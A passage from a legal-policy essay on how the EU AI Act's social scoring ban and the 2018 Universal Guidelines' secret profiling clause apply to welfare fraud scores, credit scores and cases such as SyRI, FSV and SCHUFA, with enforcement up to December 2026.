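Under the EU's Act, the scheme is lawful if officials calculate the points without AI. If they use AI, its legality is uncertain. Tax records have little to do with buses, so the contexts are probably unrelated. A low scorer pays more than a high scorer, which fits the guidelines' definition of unfavourable treatment. But a court might decide that someone who pays the normal fare is not disadvantaged, and the guidelines do not specify whether withholding a reward counts.

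The opposite is true of a welfare agency's AI fraud score that uses the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The 2018 scoring clause allows it because the score has one purpose. The clause on secret profiling might apply, but only if the agency kept the system secret. The Commission guidelines list an almost identical score as prohibited. The agency could argue that nationality is relevant because it affects which benefits a household may claim. That would justify checking the household's eligibility, but hardly treating the claimant as more likely to commit fraud. If the agency scored claimants on contradictions between their own declarations, the system would probably be lawful but classed as high-risk.

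The hardest case is a landlord who rejects a tenant because of a private company's credit score. The 2018 clause doesn't apply, since no government keeps the score. The EU ban can apply to a score that someone else produced, so the landlord could breach it if renting a flat is "unrelated" to borrowing money. If the score reflects unpaid loans, the two are fairly close, because a landlord also needs to know whether someone will pay. If the score draws on the applicant's friends or shopping habits, the case for a breach is much stronger. Rejecting someone over one small phone bill from years ago might also be disproportionate.

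The Act's other rules may not help this tenant much. The credit company's AI is high-risk and subject to the duties for such systems. But according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), organisations and companies that responded to a Commission consultation said it was unclear whether the high-risk list covers tenant-screening software. The Commission promised to monitor the area. Until it clarifies the point, a landlord's screening tool could fall outside both the ban and the high-risk duties.

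### Whether the ban is useful

Genicot argues that the EU ban does more than guard against a future authoritarian government, even though the Act allows credit scoring, recruitment scoring and most of the other scoring that Europeans encounter. In his view, a score becomes "social" through the way someone uses it, so the same number can be lawful at a bank and unlawful elsewhere. A person could then challenge a harmful use without proving that the score was illegal from the start.

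Genicot compares the scoring ban with the rule on automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, about a German credit score, the Court of Justice applied that rule by looking at how heavily lenders relied on the score. The privacy rule has exceptions, such as consent, but the scoring ban has none.

The Commission guidelines largely agree with Genicot, but they are not independent support. He sent a draft of his article to the officials writing the guidelines, who reproduced some of his statements directly.

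The breadth that Genicot welcomes also makes it hard to predict what the ban covers. Almost anything people do with others is social behaviour. A ride-hailing company that offers its best-rated drivers the most profitable trips leaves the others with worse ones, which is arguably unfavourable treatment. Whether two contexts are related is usually a matter of degree. A borrower's social network may help to predict repayment, and the word "unrelated" does not settle whether society should then let lenders use it. The recital that protects lawful evaluation is nearly circular, since a company consults the Act to find out whether its scoring is lawful. The Commission guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment on several of these points.

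One could conclude that the EU should regulate scoring instead of banning it. Scores are often used to allocate something scarce. During the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals used them to decide which patients would get ventilators, and they would have had to choose even without a score. A regulator could identify the risk AI adds to each kind of scoring and set rules for that risk.

The complaint about uncertainty is justified. In its 2026 report, the Commission reviewed reported AI incidents and classed algorithms that flag housing-benefit recipients for fraud as high-risk, though its guidelines treat some welfare-fraud scores as prohibited. Either classification can be correct, depending on the data, but an agency planning such a system would struggle to know in advance which applied.

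The argument for regulating social scoring without banning it is weaker. The Act already regulates much of the most consequential scoring as high-risk, and the ban adds a limit on the worst uses. A welfare agency could thoroughly document a score based on nationality, put an official in charge of it and still treat claimants unjustly.

The European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy has asked for a firmer ban. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority on Article 5(1)(c), it called for an "unambiguous ban without regulatory loopholes", citing the Universal Guidelines and UNESCO's Recommendation in support. The comments document a link between the Guidelines and the EU ban, but they were written after the Act became law, so they are not evidence of how the ban was drafted.

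The examples in CAIDP's submission also fit the 2018 scoring clause poorly. They include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Rotterdam's welfare algorithms, an Austrian system for classifying job seekers and a Meta advertising tool. The clause would have allowed them, because most are scores or classifications with one main purpose, and a city or a company ran some of them. The Universal Guidelines' separate duty to avoid unfair bias suits them better.

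CAIDP also objected to a provision that lets suppliers exempt some systems from the high-risk rules, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Genicot's reading of the Act addresses much of this concern, because a system on the high-risk list cannot be exempted if it profiles people, and scoring people is always a form of profiling.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Authorities could use the Act's powers to enforce the ban only from 2 August 2026, the date given in the Commission's 2026 report. FPF gives 2 August 2025. The dates differ because the Act applied in stages. Its provisions on penalties and on appointing national authorities applied from the earlier date, but the chapter that gives those authorities their powers of investigation applied only from the later one. In May 2026, member states were still choosing their authorities.

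The same report contains little evidence about scoring. The Commission looked at 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Its examples of incidents that the Act's bans might cover involved live biometric identification and emotion recognition at work. Most member states saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because nobody had experience enforcing it yet.

Lawmakers amended the list in 2026 to ban AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists social scoring among the nine practices now prohibited, and there is no sign that the amendments changed the wording of the social scoring ban. In the same package, the Commission had proposed delaying the duties for listed high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Such a delay makes the ban more important in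 the meantime, because a score that falls just outside it does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties.

Denmark was early to carry out inspections. In September 2026 its digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, which supervises the country's scoring ban, announced that it had completed its first checks for prohibited AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The checks covered telemarketing and other industries, but it is unclear whether inspectors looked at scoring. FPF knew of no enforcement action over social scoring in the EU, and none appears to have followed by December 2026.

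## Secret profiling after 2018: duties to disclose instead of a ban

The Public Voice never defined "secret", and the reach of the ban on secret profiling depends almost entirely on that word. Consider a benefits office that runs software to pick out claimants who may be committing fraud. The office could hide any of four things:

- The software's existence. If the ban covers only this, the office has to announce that it runs the software and can keep everything else to itself.
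- Its coverage, meaning whose files it processes. The office would have to tell each claimant that the software had assessed them.
- Its method. The office would have to disclose which data the software uses and how it weighs them, for instance that a sudden rise in savings counts for more than a change of address.
- Its results. The office would have to tell claimants their scores, or at least that the software had flagged them.

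An institution can hide one of these without hiding the others. The draft banned secret profiles, which suggests hidden results, while the final version bans secret systems, which more naturally suggests systems whose existence is hidden.

The Public Voice's aim of independent accountability supports a broader reading, because it requires more than an announcement that the software exists. A judge or journalist checking the software needs to know how it works, and a claimant trying to correct a mistake needs to know that it was used to assess her and what the result was.

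### What investigators need to hide

One objection to a broad ban is that some investigations fail if the target knows about them. If the office tells a man that it flagged him because his savings rose suddenly, he can move the money to his brother's account before an inspector calls. If it publishes the method, others can avoid being flagged.

The usual reply is that a system can be public while individual files stay closed. People know that the police tap phones, and courts can examine the rules for doing it, but the police don't tell a suspect when they start listening. Similarly, a benefits office can disclose that it uses software to detect fraud, since a fraudster gains little from knowing only that. It can also disclose whom the software checks, if it checks every claimant. The office can withhold a result while it investigates and disclose it afterwards, when it no longer has much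 reason for secrecy.

Whether to disclose the method is a harder question, and the answer depends on the indicator. Nobody can change their age to avoid a flag. If people respond to a published indicator by declaring income they used to hide, the office has achieved its aim. The objection to disclosure is strongest for indicators that a fraudster can easily fake, such as deposits above a certain size. The office could still show those indicators in confidence to a judge or regulator.

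### The GDPR's rules and exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, five months before the launch of the Universal Guidelines. The regulation requires organisations to tell people how they use personal data, and to tell them more when decisions are automated, but it does not ban secret profiling.

Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people, without being asked, who it is, why it is using their data and who will receive the data. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, which fraud software mostly uses. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data on them and get a copy. A score about an identifiable person is personal data, so the copy should include it. In principle, these articles deal with profiling whose existence, coverage or results are hidden.

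The disclosure duties reveal less about how profiling works. An organisation is clearly required to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" only when it makes automated decisions regulated by Article 22. That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If an official looks at the software's output before deciding, the organisation can argue that Article 22 does not apply and that it therefore does not have to explain the logic to anyone.

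The exceptions are widest where governments most want secrecy. Article 14 excuses an organisation from giving notice if doing so would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. Article 23 lets the EU or a member state restrict all these rights by law to protect interests such as criminal investigations, taxation and social security. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of fundamental rights. Police work falls under a separate directive with similar exceptions.

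### Two Dutch fraud systems

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerned a system much like the benefits office's software. Dutch law had provided a basis for SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) since 2014. The Minister of Social Affairs linked the files of municipalities, the tax authority and other agencies at their request, and looked for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine personal data that fell outside them.

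The state explained the scoring only in outline. A person received points for each risk indicator that applied to them, with more points for rarer indicators. A total above a preset cut-off counted as a potential hit. Analysts then checked for errors, and the minister could send the agencies a "risk report" naming the person as worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

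SyRI's existence was public, since Parliament had legislated for it and the ministry had to announce each project in the Government Gazette. But the state did not disclose the indicators, the risk model or the data used in each project to the public or to the people concerned. It had no legal duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them, although they could ask to see the register. It also withheld the model from the judges, arguing that citizens could adjust their conduct if they knew the indicators. The judges therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts.

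The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, but found the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". A person could hardly contest a risk report without knowing how it came about. No one could check either whether SyRI discriminated against poor people or immigrants. This was a danger because the authorities had used it only in what they called problem districts. The judges also criticised the lack of an independent review before each project.

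The ruling was narrower than a ban on secret methods. The judges wanted insight into the model "or at least" further legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it, so they might have accepted a hidden model that an independent body had inspected. They also declined to decide whether SyRI made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the 2018 clause covered only systems whose existence was hidden, it would have allowed SyRI, which the court stopped under the human rights convention.

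Three weeks after the judgment, on 27 February 2020, the Dutch tax authority switched off a fraud register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found about half a million entries on at least 244,273 people. Staff had entered anonymous tips, police reports and the output of the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithms. They consulted the register when assessing tax returns and benefit claims, and some models for estimating fraud by businesses used its data. The FSV was partly a profiling system and partly a blacklist used in other profiling.

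Most people on the register did not know they were listed. When the authority questioned a taxpayer because of a tip, it might write only that "our data" suggested undeclared income. A 2017 instruction reminded staff that a taxpayer facing a fine had a right to see the file, and told them to remove papers that could identify an informant. Protecting an informant is a legitimate reason to hide a source, but it does not explain why the authority also hid the register from people who asked.

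Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the decision that fined the finance minister €3.7 million, describes the harm to people on the list. Those who asked to see their data did not learn that they were listed, so they could not exercise their rights. Officials labelled some people fraudsters without a proper investigation, and often failed to record it when an investigation cleared someone. The tax authority automatically refused some requests for payment plans because the person was listed. Internal documents gave foreign nationality as a reason for further checks, and gifts to mosques as a sign of possible fraud.

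The decision imposed six fines. The largest, €1 million, was for processing data without a legal basis, and the others were for vague purposes, inaccurate data, excessive storage, weak security and late consultation of the ministry's privacy officer. None was for failing to inform people or for withholding data from those who asked. The regulator mentioned the secrecy in explaining how serious the case was, but its investigation had not covered the duties to inform people and give them access to their data. The fines therefore show that a regulator can punish a secret register heavily without ruling on whether its secrecy was lawful.

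The 2018 clause fits FSV better than any other case here, because the tax authority hid the register's existence, coverage and contents. Later disclosure only partly remedied this. By early 2022 the authority had written to about 200,000 people, but only about half had learned why they were listed, and in some cases the authority no longer knew the reason.

### Credit scores and trade secrets

Companies usually defend hidden methods as trade secrets. In the SCHUFA case, a German applicant who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA about the information behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed a score of 85.96 per cent and described its method in broad terms, but refused to say which data it had used or how it had weighted them. A rejected borrower can learn very little from such a score.

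SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe people no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could give none because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

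The same reasoning could apply to a fraud flag that officials almost always follow. The Hague judges had already found that a SyRI risk report significantly affected the person's private life. But a government, unlike SCHUFA, can pass a law to authorise the automated decision and restrict the right to an explanation.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what the explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to say how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with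 one fewer unpaid bill.

The firm had also relied on trade secrecy. The judges ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the judges ruled that member states may not do this.

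This solves much of the problem with hidden methods, at least for companies, because an outsider checks the secret method rather than the firm that profits from it or a customer who might leak it. The Dutch state could have offered the judges in the SyRI case something similar, which would have answered its worry that fraudsters would adapt.

### The AI Act's partial disclosures

The EU AI Act does not ban secret profiling as such, but several of its provisions come close.

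Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime if it relies solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not reduce secrecy, because it forbids the prediction even if the police publish every detail of the method and allows a secret system that also uses facts about an actual offence.

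Under Article 26(11), organisations that use listed high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The benefits office could comply by including a sentence in a letter, without revealing the score or the method. For law enforcement, the Act refers instead to the police data directive, which lets member states delay or omit such information.

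Article 86 lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, which covers part of the method and part of the result. The decision must rest on the output of a listed high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if an official made the final decision. But it arises only after a decision. If the software flags a claimant and an inspector clears them without telling them, they may have no decision to ask about. The flag could still stay on file, as it often did in FSV. Other laws can also make exceptions to the right.

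Article 49 addresses the problem of systems whose existence is hidden. It requires suppliers of most listed high-risk systems to register them in an EU database, and public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Anyone could then look up the benefits office's software. The public entry includes a short description of the data and the operating logic, so it also reveals a little about how the system works.

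For policing, migration, asylum and border control, however, the entries go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Suppliers may omit the description of data and logic from those entries. The public therefore won't learn from the register that a police force has bought a profiling system, and even the authorities with access may not learn from it how the system works. Protecting investigations can justify hiding a suspect's file, and perhaps a few indicators, but hardly the existence of the system.

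Some tax systems could also be left out of the register because a recital excludes AI used by tax and customs authorities in administrative proceedings from the law-enforcement part of the high-risk list. Unless another entry on the list applies, as one may for benefits, the duties in Articles 26, 49 and 86 would not apply to a modern successor to FSV's tax algorithms. The GDPR would still apply, but it also applied to the Dutch tax authority during FSV's last 21 months.

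### Hidden profiling in 2025 and 2026

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) argues for going well beyond disclosure. It concerns risk profiling, which Amnesty defines as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. Its researchers reviewed 133 peer-reviewed publications from 1965 to 2026, consulted nine academic experts and drew on earlier investigations in nine countries, but did not investigate any new individual cases.

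In several of the examples, people could not see the methods or results. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored recipients between zero and one since 2010, and 32 million people live in households that receive its benefits. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the source code in 2023 and found that low income, unemployment and living in a deprived area raised a person's score. CNAF published its current code on 15 January 2026, while a lawsuit by a coalition of campaigners was pending. This disclosed the scoring method but not each family's score.

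Sweden's social insurance agency had used a scoring system since at least 2013. Journalists found that it disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. The agency stopped using the system after the data protection authority opened an investigation. In Britain, Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of police forces used data-driven systems to try to predict crime.

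These cases do not show how common hidden profiling is, because Amnesty International chose them to fit its definition and nobody can count systems that remain entirely secret. In France, Sweden and the FSV affair, campaigners or journalists did much of the work of uncovering the systems, often years after the systems had started. The notices that the GDPR requires had not revealed them.

Amnesty International concludes that risk profiling in policing, migration and social security is inherently discriminatory and that states should ban it, even when an official makes the final decision. For other uses, it recommends public registers, disclosure of source code where applicable, and notice to the people affected. It would still allow checks based on concrete facts, such as a mismatch between the income a claimant declares and what an employer reports.

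If Amnesty is right, the 2018 clause is too weak, because an institution could comply with it by discriminating openly. But Amnesty's evidence supports a ban on many existing systems better than a ban on all of them. One of its examples is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. The report cites a finding that VioGén's performance was reasonable, but also a leaked document on 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers. 14 of the women had received a low or unspecified risk rating. The police could reasonably stop trusting such ratings, but they would still have to decide which women to protect first.

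The random checks the report suggests are a better answer to the worry about secrecy. A benefits office that picks files at random can publish its whole method, because knowing the method would not help a fraudster avoid selection. The office would probably catch fewer fraudsters per inspection than with an accurate model, but it would have no hidden indicators to defend.

Changes to EU law could postpone or weaken some of the duties to disclose. The Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, including the notice required by Article 26. The proposed delay did not cover the article on explanations, but it covered the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the right to an explanation depends on those rules.

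In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. One would make it easier for companies to justify fully automated decisions about contracts, by specifying that such a decision can be "necessary" even if a human could have made it. Another would let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Organisations could try to use that against people gathering evidence for a lawsuit or a newspaper, the kind of work that has often exposed hidden profiling.
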